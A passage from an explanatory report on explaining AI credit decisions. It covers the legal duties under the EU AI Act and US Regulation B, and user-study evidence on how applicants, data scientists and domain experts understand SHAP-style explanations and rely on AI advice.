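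Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and it is unclear how much of it the GDPR displaces. The institute advises companies to answer under both laws when in doubt. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR in the same package as the AI Act amendments. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the AI Act amendments have become law but the GDPR proposals are still under negotiation.

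### Principal reasons in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant an *adverse-action notice*. If the notice does not include the specific principal reasons for the refusal, Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to provide them on request. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score does not meet this requirement.

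The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can pick the inputs on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. In an additive model, the first method ranks the inputs in the same order as their SHAP values, since both measure the gap from the average. The loan applicant's reasons would be her payment rate, at −15, followed by her open loans, at −8. The second method could produce different reasons because it uses a different comparison group.

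The commentary does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Number of open loans" would therefore be an acceptable reason, although a reader with little credit experience could not tell from it whether five loans are too many or too few. The US duty mainly concerns the mechanism, and applicants have to work out most of the meaning.

Lenders that use AI remain responsible for adverse-action notices even when another company supplies the model, according to a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ruling described in FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*. The bureau amended Regulation B with effect from July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns these notices. The changes cover indirect discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes.

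### How NIST and ISO define the terms

NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying an AI system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of the system's designed purpose. This is Broniatowski's distinction, although the definition of interpretability does not mention any particular reader.

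An earlier NIST publication gives the reader a larger part. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, whose co-authors include Broniatowski, propose that a system should do the following:

- **Explanation:** provide evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** provide explanations that the intended recipients understand.
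- **Explanation accuracy:** provide explanations that correctly reflect how it produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** operate only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Who reads a letter about the loan affects whether it is meaningful and how much detail it needs, but not whether it correctly describes the computation. Because readers need different amounts of detail, Phillips and colleagues allow the measure of accuracy to vary with the audience. They give the example of a tornado warning, which a wide public can understand and act on quickly even though it leaves out why forecasters issued it.

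The fourth principle matters when an applicant is unusual. If the lender's past applicants all had some credit history, the model should not score someone who has none. Even an accurate, clear explanation of a score would not help much if the model had no basis for producing it.

Phillips and colleagues also apply the principles to people, whose explanations are often inaccurate. In studies of "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. This could be a problem under Article 86, because the lender has to explain the decision as well as the score. If the officer hesitated over the 31 and then refused the loan on a hunch, their stated reasons may be less accurate than the SHAP values.

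ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI vocabulary, defines explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. Like Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability, this combines both aims in one word and does not specify which humans. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a later technical specification on explainability and interpretability, deals mainly with matching explanation methods to different stakeholders' objectives. The "meaningful" principle is more useful than the ISO vocabulary for judging whether a particular applicant understood her letter, because a lender can check it by asking her.

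### Does anyone have to test whether readers understood?

Neither these articles of the AI Act nor the US notice rules expressly require such a test. Article 9 of the AI Act comes closest. It requires providers to test high-risk systems, using metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, to ensure that they comply with requirements that include Articles 13 and 14. Arguably, a provider cannot show that overseers can interpret an output correctly without trying it on some of them. A provider could answer that Articles 13 and 14 regulate design, so reviewing the screens and instructions is enough. Technical standards might settle the question, but they are late.

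Under Article 86, the lender may learn that its explanation failed only if the applicant objects. The penalties give it little reason to check beforehand. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center noted in 2025 that the Act sets no direct sanction for violating Article 86, whereas a company that fails to tell people about its use of a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

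NIST's framework recommends that organisations define, assess and document how proficient their operators are. This could include testing the loan officer, but the recommendation is voluntary and does not cover the applicant.

The "meaningful" principle is voluntary too, but establishing that a system meets it requires finding out what recipients understood. Phillips and colleagues describe several methods. Researchers ask people to predict the model's output for a new case, or how the output would change if one input changed. They also compare people's decisions with and without the explanation, or ask people to rate it. Asking how the output would change would expose the applicant's mistake about her loans. She would expect to gain about 5 points by closing three of them, but the model would give her 11.

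Phillips and colleagues judge explanations between people by whether the audience reaches the conclusion the explainer intended and whether its members agree on what that conclusion is. Forensic scientists who testify to juries often fail on both criteria. In the research that Phillips and colleagues cite, most types of explanation these experts gave were misleading or prone to confusion. A lender could apply the same criteria to a draft refusal letter by showing it to a few dozen people who know nothing about the model and asking each why the applicant was refused and what she could do about it.

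## What readers need to know about numbers and AI

Suppose the lender shows its draft refusal letter to 40 people and half of them misread it. To improve the letter, the lender has to find out what knowledge or skills those readers lacked. Someone who struggles with percentages needs different help from someone who is good at arithmetic but has never heard of SHAP. Knowledge of lending matters too, but people who know a lot about lending can still lack the skills below.

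### Five gaps and the mistakes they cause

**Numeracy** is skill in using numbers such as percentages, odds and rates. Without it, the applicant might take the −15 beside her payment rate to mean 15% below average instead of 15 points below. She would then subtract 7.5 from the average of 50 instead of 15, and think her late payments had lowered her score half as much as they did. The Berlin Numeracy Test has only four questions, so it is short enough to include in a user study. One question is how often a five-sided die will show an odd number in 50 throws. Its designers meant the test for educated people, so a lender that tests the general public may need easier questions.

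**Chart reading**, or graph literacy, helps readers understand the ICE curve, which falls as the number of loans rises. Many charts in the news have time along the bottom, and an applicant used to those might think her score has been dropping for years. The Graph Literacy Scale tests this skill with 13 questions, and a short version has four. Researchers often ask people to rate themselves instead. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, used statements such as "I have graphed a lot of data in the past". Such statements are mostly about making charts, a different skill from reading them.

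**Knowing what a model is** means, at a minimum, knowing that it calculates a score from inputs its developers chose, using patterns in past cases. An applicant who doesn't know this may see that her salary is missing from the list of contributions and assume the lender was happy with it, when in fact the model never received it. Collaris and colleagues measured this kind of knowledge with a five-step self-rating that runs from no knowledge of AI to "demonstrated expertise". Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, added a quiz on computing and AI that they wrote with the staff of a university course. The quiz is more reliable than a self-rating but probably too hard for most loan applicants. The lender could instead ask them whether the model used their salary.

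**Knowing how the explanation method works** is a separate kind of knowledge, which even an experienced programmer may lack. The −8 for an applicant's five loans compares her with the average applicant. She might instead read it as the total number of points the loans took off her score and expect to score 39 if she closed them all, when closing just three would bring her to 42. The simplest test is to ask people what a number in the explanation stands for. In a small evaluation in *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) showed three specialists if-then rules and feature attributions for the same model side by side. The one without a background in explainable AI found it harder to connect the two.

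**Need for cognition**, the liking for effortful thinking, affects whether people use the skills they have. If the applicant stops reading the counterfactual explanation before it mentions her credit history, she may close three loans and apply again, and the lender will refuse her again. Researchers can measure need for cognition by having people rate how far they agree with six statements, such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun". Collaris and colleagues call the result "cognitive skills", but the scale measures how much people enjoy thinking, not how well they do it. Someone who dislikes effortful thinking may still read a loan letter carefully because they need the money.

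A wrong answer does not always show which skill the reader lacked. The applicant who read her −8 as 1.6 points per loan divided correctly and might do well on a numeracy test, but she lacked knowledge of the model.

### Numbers impress people with and without AI training

Ehsan and colleagues found that many people trust numbers they cannot make sense of, and that training in AI does not prevent this.

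The participants were 96 students from a university AI course in the US and 83 crowdworkers with no knowledge of programming or AI. All were 25 or younger, and the two groups had similar levels of education. They imagined being stranded on another planet and depending on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They then watched videos of three robots, each of which succeeded once and failed once.

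All three robots made exactly the same moves, because the same trained program chose them. Only their commentary differed:

- The first robot gave reasons in ordinary sentences, for example that it had to wait for a break between the boulders.
- The second only announced its moves, as in "I will stand still".
- The third displayed five unlabelled numbers. These were Q-values, the program's estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring.

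The program picks the move with the highest Q-value. People cannot tell from the numbers why that move is better, and nobody told the participants what the numbers were.

Participants ranked the robots by how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired and whether they deserved a second chance. They explained each ranking in writing. Overall, both the students and the crowdworkers preferred the robot that gave reasons. The students' odds of giving the numerical robot a higher rank were 2.15 times those of the crowdworkers, while the crowdworkers viewed the robot that announced its moves more favourably.

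The students ranked the numerical robot as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, even though they found it harder to understand. The crowdworkers had no clear preference between the two on intelligence, though they preferred the announcing robot on every other measure. The same program chose the moves for all three robots, so nobody had good reason to rate the numerical robot as more intelligent than another.

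Participants' written answers suggest that the groups were impressed for different reasons. Students took the numbers as evidence of a method. One did not understand the method but "could see that it was using some mathematical calculations". Others expected to use the numbers for debugging once they had worked out what the numbers meant. A few worked out that each number belonged to a move and that the robot chose the move with the highest number. Even they could not have diagnosed much, because Q-values do not show how the program came to prefer a move.

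Some crowdworkers associated numbers with precision, and some thought the robot was intelligent because they couldn't understand its output. The crowdworkers also used the plain announcements to check that the robot was doing what it said, which Ehsan and colleagues had not intended.

Ehsan and colleagues measured impressions and did not ask anyone to predict a robot's next move, so we do not know how well either group understood the commentary. Students and crowdworkers may also differ in ways other than AI training. Five unlabelled numbers are an extreme case too, since a refusal letter would at least name the input beside each number. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an applicant who is satisfied with −15, −8 and +4 understood them. They also suggest that a developer who finds the numbers reassuring is a poor judge of whether the letter needs them.

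### Data scientists misread explanations too

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use software that explains models, called interpretability tools. Six used an additive model that comes with a curve for each input. The other five used SHAP charts for a model made of many small decision trees. Both models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, using US census data from 1994.

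The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the real ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average. This is roughly what happens when an analyst fills in missing ages carelessly, and it made the predictions spike at 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed this problem. One participant saw the spike and didn't know what caused it, but accepted it because "the explanation clearly shows it". Only one person noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names. On average, participants caught 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

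The charts correctly showed that the model treated 38-year-olds differently. Participants needed to suspect that a spike at exactly the average age came from the data rather than from a real difference in people's earnings. Some instead used the chart to rationalize the spike.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and tools. They gave participants access to a tutorial and asked them what the axes of each chart represented. One axis always showed a score, such as the SHAP value, and very few people could say what it meant.

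| Description of the score axis | Chart of one prediction | Chart of one input | Chart of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

People in the bottom row often mistook the scores for the model's predictions. In the loan example, this would be like reading −8 as the applicant's credit score.

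The researchers showed about half the participants charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw the real charts, but they were just as willing to deploy it. Across the survey, about two-thirds of participants leaned towards deployment.

Experience helped somewhat. People who had used machine learning for longer, or who used it more in their daily work, answered more multiple-choice questions about the charts correctly. Those with longer experience were also more reluctant to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues had not planned these analyses, however. There were also exceptions. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in age, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in rearranged charts.

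Even people who can read a chart may not read it carefully. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 machine-learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. A control group had no explanations, and the others had either static charts or interactive tools. Those with static charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The interactive tools took more effort to use and did not solve the problem.

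The researchers attribute this to *satisficing*, or settling for the first answer that seems good enough. In their example, a model predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. A person who is asked what would change its prediction for a 37-year-old survivor might suggest raising the passenger's age to 70, since older people were less likely to survive. This answer is plausible but wrong, because the passenger was travelling first class.

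In this experiment, prior experience with machine learning did not protect people, although that analysis was exploratory as well. This seems to conflict with the 2020 survey, possibly because the survey asked people directly what a chart displayed, whereas the experiment let them decide how closely to look. If so, experience improves people's ability to read a chart more than their willingness to study it.

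### What people expect a SHAP chart to tell them

Collaris and colleagues tested a simpler task on a much larger group. In two experiments, 546 people with at least a bachelor's degree looked at SHAP values for the predicted prices of two houses in Boston. Each person saw two of three kinds of chart. A bar chart gives each input its own bar. A waterfall plot lays the bars end to end, from the average price to the predicted one. A force plot puts all the contributions in one strip, with those that raise the price on one side and those that lower it on the other.

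After each chart, participants answered nine questions. They did about as well with bar charts as with waterfall plots, even on questions about adding contributions, which waterfall plots should make easier. They generally did worse with force plots. The researchers tentatively recommend bar charts.

Most participants could pick out the most important inputs, but when asked what would happen to the predicted price if a particular input increased, 91% expected it to rise or fall. The correct answer was "You cannot tell", since SHAP values do not describe the effect of a change. An earlier study of data scientists' mental models, which Collaris and colleagues cite, had found that users may expect feature attributions to describe such effects.

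The researchers suspect that people relied on common sense, assuming, for example, that the price goes down when crime goes up. These guesses are often right, as when the loan applicant thinks that more loans lower her score. But such guesses fail when a model has learned something strange, as the pneumonia model did about patients with asthma. Readers who rely on common sense are then least likely to notice the problem.

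### Evidence that readers' characteristics matter little

Researchers have found few differences in how well lay users with more or less skill understand explanations. If these gaps cause so many mistakes, the more skilled users should understand explanations better.

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024), Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues asked 149 people to check an AI system that flags online comments as toxic. For each comment, LIME highlighted the ten most influential words in colour, and a bar chart showed their weights. Participants had 20 minutes to review as many of the 100 comments as they could and correct the system where they disagreed. They then answered 12 questions, worth 15 points in total, on topics such as what the weights meant and how the system would classify certain words.

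The researchers compared these scores with each person's age, gender, self-rated experience of AI and five personality traits. Only age and openness, the trait that covers curiosity and interest in new ideas, had a detectable link with understanding. Scores were about half a point lower for every ten years of age, and for every extra point on a seven-point scale of openness. Together, age and the five personality traits accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Experience with AI had no detectable link with understanding. Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different.

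If that is true in general, the lender would gain little from testing its readers' skills. However, the study could not have detected most of the differences that matter here. Participants rated their own AI experience from 0 to 10, and 95% of the ratings fell between 1 and 4, so the study could not show what difference it makes to know a lot about AI. The researchers did not measure numeracy, chart reading or need for cognition, though they say the last two may matter. They also doubt their result for openness, because the short personality test they used measures that trait poorly.

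The task was also easier than understanding a credit score. In one comment, LIME gave the word "Bastard" a weight of 0.829 and the next word 0.030. Anyone who speaks English can see why the system flagged the comment, with or without the chart, but a loan applicant can't tell from everyday English that her −8 is a comparison with the average. The regression results imply that a typical participant scored about 11 out of 15 on the comment task.

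Collaris and colleagues provide stronger evidence that skill matters little, because they had a larger sample and a task that needed more arithmetic. Familiarity with charts had no detectable effect on how many questions people answered correctly. Need for cognition had only small and inconsistent effects. People who reported more knowledge of AI found the charts more informative but got slightly fewer answers right. The researchers conclude that their advice on charts applies regardless of visual literacy or experience with AI.

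That conclusion goes further than their data allow. They measured every skill by self-rating, and their participants all had degrees, which probably excluded many of the people with the weakest numeracy. We can also learn little from their results about who understands what SHAP values leave out, because 91% of participants made the same mistake, leaving little variation that differences in skill could explain.

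Self-ratings are a weakness in this research. In the study by Nimmo and colleagues, people's ratings of their own understanding of the system had a correlation of 0.014 with their test scores, which is practically zero. Data scientists seem to judge themselves better. In the 2020 survey, Kaur and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between people's confidence that they understood the charts and their accuracy in reading them. Lay readers may know too little to notice what they have missed.

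The 2020 experiment by Gleaves and colleagues tested numeracy but asked participants to rate their own understanding. Nimmo and colleagues and Collaris and colleagues tested understanding but relied on self-ratings of skill. To find out how much numeracy or chart reading matters, researchers would have to test both skill and understanding in the same people, preferably including some who find numbers difficult. Until then, the weak results could mean either that skill matters little or that researchers measured it badly.

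### Which skills a designer should measure

The lender should first test whether readers know what the numbers in this particular explanation mean, because the evidence of misunderstanding is strongest here and covers data scientists as well as lay people. One or two questions are enough. The lender could show people only the three contributions and ask what would happen to the applicant's score if she opened another loan, with "You cannot tell from this" as one of the answers. It should ask its own developers and loan officers the same question.

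Next, the lender should measure numeracy and, if the letter includes charts, chart reading, using short tests instead of self-ratings. The case for measuring them rests more on the mistakes this could plausibly prevent than on direct evidence, but the tests take only a few minutes. The results help the lender decide what to change. If only people with low numeracy misread the letter, the lender can rewrite the numbers or replace them with words. If people with high numeracy misread it just as often, the problem is probably the explanation itself. With 40 readers, the lender would be able to see only large differences between the groups.

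These tests belong in a trial of the draft letter, because a lender can't reasonably ask someone to take a maths test after refusing her a loan.

A few factual questions about AI are worth including, mainly to make sure the trial isn't made up of people who work with models. The students Ehsan and colleagues studied would have been a poor test group for a letter to the public, because they valued numbers for reasons that most applicants do not share. The surveys of data scientists show that years of experience are not a substitute for checking what someone understood.

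Need for cognition is a lower priority. If the lender worries that people skim the letter, it can record how long they spend on it and whether they remember the second half of the counterfactual. People may also finish quickly because the letter is clear, so a short reading time doesn't prove that they skimmed it.

There is little reason to collect personality scores, and the evidence so far doesn't support tailoring a letter to them. The link with age that Nimmo and colleagues found was modest and comes from a single task, but it is a good reason to include older people among the 40 readers.

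## What expertise in the subject adds

A loan officer might do no better than an applicant on a test of numeracy or knowledge of AI, but the officer has *domain expertise*, which is knowledge of the subject being decided on, in this case lending. An officer with twenty years in the job may never have heard of SHAP but knows a lot about why people fall behind on loans.

### How knowledge of lending could help or mislead

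A loan officer can compare the factors in the chart with known causes of default. Late payment is one such cause, so the −15 beside the applicant's payment rate makes sense. If the chart showed points deducted for a long credit history, the officer would have reason to suspect a fault in the data.

An officer can also notice what the model leaves out. The model counts the applicant's loans but not how much she owes, and five small store loans may add up to less than one car loan. The officer can sometimes recognise an exception too, such as a fruit grower who earns most of the year's income at harvest, so pays late every spring and catches up every autumn. A low payment rate is a weaker sign of trouble for that grower than for most applicants.

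The same knowledge could also mislead an officer. One who already thinks that people with many loans are reckless may accept the −8 without checking whether all five loans belong to the applicant. Another may believe from experience that trouble starts at the sixth loan, and so dismiss the ICE curve, which falls more between two and five loans than between five and eight, even if the lender's records support the curve.

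Or the officer may ignore the explanation. People like to decide from the gist, and an experienced officer may see that 31 is well below 50 and read no further. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, reviewed research on professionals who use AI and found that they often find explanations frustrating and unhelpful, so they do not engage with them. Some professionals value only certain kinds of explanation. MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* describes a project with child-welfare screeners, over 90% of whom found a chart of each factor's contribution useful. They disliked a display that compared the case with past cases, although the researchers had expected it to increase the screeners' trust.

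It also matters when professionals read an explanation. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* reports that clinicians want one most when the AI disagrees with them. But if professionals read the AI's reasons only when they disagree with it, nobody checks those reasons when both make the same mistake.

### Experts follow advice less, including good advice

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 crowdworkers. Participants read tutors' replies to a student who had just solved a maths problem and judged whether the praise in each reply was effective. Effective praise refers to the student's effort, for example, rather than only saying "good job". Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had already decided the correct answers.

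Everyone took a training module on praise and then judged 20 replies in each of five conditions. In one, they worked alone. In the other four, they saw a verdict from the language model GPT-4 by itself, with written reasons, with the relevant words highlighted, or with both. The researchers arranged for the AI to be wrong about four of every 20 replies. The table shows the percentage of replies that people misjudged.

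| What people saw | AI wrong: tutors | AI wrong: crowdworkers | AI right: tutors | AI right: crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Verdict only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Verdict, highlighting and reasons | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

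When shown the AI's verdict, both groups made fewer mistakes if the AI was right and more if it was wrong. Both effects were larger for the crowdworkers. Since the AI was right 80% of the time, following it helped overall. With the verdict and highlighting, the crowdworkers judged 76.2% of the replies correctly and the tutors 70.7%, both less than the AI alone.

The tutors' caution would have been an advantage with a worse AI. Suppose the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases and people behave as they did when they saw only the verdict. The tutors' accuracy is then

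$$0.794a+0.340(1-a)$$

and the crowdworkers' accuracy is

$$0.866a+0.245(1-a)$$

The two are equal when $a$ is about 0.57, so the tutors would do better only if the AI were right less than 57% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably notice that the AI was often wrong and change their behaviour.

The tutors' expertise at this task is doubtful. Without AI, they judged 69.6% of the replies correctly, compared with 71.4% for the crowdworkers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22, compared with 39 for the crowdworkers. The findings may apply more to people who consider themselves experts than to people who are better at the task.

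*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts discounted even superior advice and novices followed even poor advice. People's beliefs about their own expertise could be enough to produce this pattern. The paper's own study concerns how expert people believe they are, whatever their credentials.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), which looked at investment decisions, people with less investment expertise moved further towards the AI's advice on every behavioural measure than the 88 people with more expertise, even though the more expert group gave the AI higher ratings for moral trust. This analysis was exploratory. Expert quiz players also erred towards caution in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026). They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and it misled them 1.7% of the time.

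*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports a larger contrast, between dermatologists and non-experts who did a task about art. The dermatologists were reluctant to change their answers whether or not the AI was right. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own 85% of the time, compared with 67% for the non-experts. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts. The two groups did different tasks, so expertise may not explain the whole gap.

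Length of experience seems to matter less than one might expect. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* compared dermatologists above and below five years of experience and found no significant difference in how much the AI improved their accuracy. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that radiographers were more accurate than students whether the AI was right or wrong, but not significantly. Some of the radiographers were newly qualified and may have differed little from final-year students. All participants also viewed the images on personal devices, where training may help less.

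### What an explanation adds for experts and non-experts

These comparisons concern advice in general. To find out whether expertise affects the value of explanations, researchers have to show people the same advice with and without an explanation.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, studied 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The second group often read chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists. Everyone received eight X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis that was always correct. For half the X-rays, the researchers meant to add arrows pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis. Some participants believed the advice came from an AI and others believed it came from a radiologist, but a radiologist on the research team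 had prepared all of it.

The arrows raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.66% (p = 0.042). The radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.41%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.120). Gaube and colleagues conclude that non-specialists benefit more, but they did not report testing whether the two gains differed. The radiologists also had little room to improve. On the hardest X-ray, the arrows seemed to help them considerably too.

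The advice in this study was always right, so a physician could be accurate simply by agreeing with it. The arrows may have helped people see what was wrong with the patient or only made the advice more persuasive. In the team's earlier experiment with the same X-rays, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice.

Experiments with other specialists give mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone and 87.7% accurate with an AI's predictions. Adding a map of the pixels that most influenced each prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

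*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Individual results varied, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same. The designers modelled the explanations on how dermatologists reason, which may be why they worked better than a map of pixels.

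Clinicians estimating fetal age also varied in how they responded to explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, explanations did not significantly change how much the clinicians relied on the model or said they trusted it. Those who found the explanations helpful became more confident about some estimates and less confident about others, while the confidence of the rest changed little. The first group may have been using the explanations to decide which predictions to doubt.

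Researchers can also test the same kind of participant on different subjects. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, asked 782 people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 to predict whether an area's main type of tree was spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending. Each person judged 32 cases, first alone and then with a model's prediction. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw one of four explanations: how important each input was overall, how much each input contributed to this prediction, similar past cases, or a counterfactual.

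Wang and Yin checked whether the explanations helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. The results differed greatly between the two tasks. In the forest task, many of the explanations did none of these things.

This fits the idea that people need something to compare a model's reasons with. Most people can form a view on whether previous arrests make another offence more likely, but few know how altitude affects spruce. However, the participants were not criminologists, and some of their views on reoffending may have been prejudice. The two tasks also differ in ways unrelated to knowledge, such as how strongly people feel about crime.

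In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' prior knowledge of a claim did not significantly affect how often they agreed with an AI's verdict on it. They judged each claim with the AI's help and reported how much they had already known about it. When they knew nothing about a claim, they rated explanations of the verdict as more useful than no explanation. Participants reported full knowledge of a claim only 2.5% of the time, so the study had few experts to compare with everyone else.

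### Do experts catch wrong advice because of the explanation?

An officer who overrides a wrong score may have spotted a strange reason in the chart, or may have ignored the chart and reached the right decision from the file. To tell these apart, researchers need to compare how well people decide alone, with the advice, and with both the advice and its explanation. Some of the advice must be wrong.

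Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. The clinicians saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used.

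| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two points of the loss from the biased models, but this could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A useful effect is possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave the clinicians about four points worse off than without AI.

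One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The clinicians knew enough medicine to see that weak bones do not cause pneumonia. They also had to realise that the model had based its prediction on the highlighted bone, and that a model can learn such a shortcut. Jabbour similarly says that a clinician has to understand what an explanation means. The trial had no lay participants, so it cannot show whether medical knowledge gave any protection.

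The tutoring study included both tutors and crowdworkers in every condition. When the AI was wrong and people saw only its verdict, the tutors answered correctly 34% of the time and the crowdworkers 24.5%. The tutors seem to have done better because they stuck to their own judgement more often, which also lowered their accuracy when the AI was right. Greater skill does not explain the gap, since the two groups did almost equally well on the same replies without AI. Written reasons do not explain it either, since the tutors' figure fell to 25% when they were shown.

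Experts sometimes pay attention to an AI's evidence, with mixed results. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared physicians' answers with and without a language model's help. When the physicians were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if its citation supported the answer and 34% of the time if it did not. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 35% of the time with a supporting citation and 92% of the time without one. The physicians judged whether a citation supported the model's answer, and some may have judged it generously because they already agreed with the answer.

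Experts' skill protects them from wrong AI advice only on cases they know how to handle. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 physicians decided how to treat complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without AI, they chose the best treatment only 47.1% of the time. Physicians who do not know the right treatment cannot recognize wrong advice just by comparing it with their own answer, so an explanation that exposed the error would be especially useful to them.

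Some evidence suggests that explanations can help in this way. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes an experiment in which clinicians given explanations did better overall at agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, people diagnosing genetic syndromes lost more confidence after a wrong prediction if they saw which parts of the face the model had used, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm the difference.

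*The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI's recommendations came with more explanation, though they did not follow the recommendations more often. They may have become better at choosing which recommendations to follow. They also showed some dislike of the more sophisticated AI.

Experts who reject wrong advice probably do so mainly because they can already do the task or prefer their own answer. An older experiment that did not focus on experts supports this. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) found that people could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, and that explanations did not significantly change this. The exceptions are encouraging, but there are too few to show which explanations help.

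### Combining knowledge of AI with knowledge of lending

The developer, the loan officer and the applicant differ in what they know about scoring models and about lending. A credit analyst who builds scoring models and has worked in lending would know about both.

| Person | Knowledge of AI | Domain expertise | What researchers have tested | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | High | Low | Reading charts and deciding whether to deploy a model | Whether developers catch wrong advice in single cases |
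| Loan officer | Low | High | Accepting and rejecting advice, mostly in medicine | Whether lending experts behave like clinicians |
| Applicant | Low | Low | Understanding explanations, and following advice about other people or things | Whether people read more carefully when the decision is about them |
| Credit analyst | High | High | Very little | Whether having both kinds of knowledge helps more than either alone |

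The developer's row is based on studies like the one where data scientists accepted a spike in earnings at age 38. A developer may find it even harder to spot a fault that only a lender would notice, such as a low payment rate that just reflects when fruit growers get paid.

The loan officer's row has the most experiments, but the researchers did not recruit professionals by how much they knew about AI. Putting clinicians and tutors in that row assumes that most of them know little about it. The applicant has little expertise in the subject, except that she knows her own record better than anyone at the lender does.

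Gaube and colleagues come closest to testing subject expertise and knowledge of AI together. Their participants rated their own knowledge of AI from 1 to 5, and each extra point was associated with 1.34 times the odds of a correct diagnosis. The researchers suggest this might be because the radiologists rated their knowledge of AI higher than the other physicians did. They did not test whether knowledge of AI helped the radiologists more than the others. All the advice was correct, so they also could not test whether this knowledge helps people catch mistakes.

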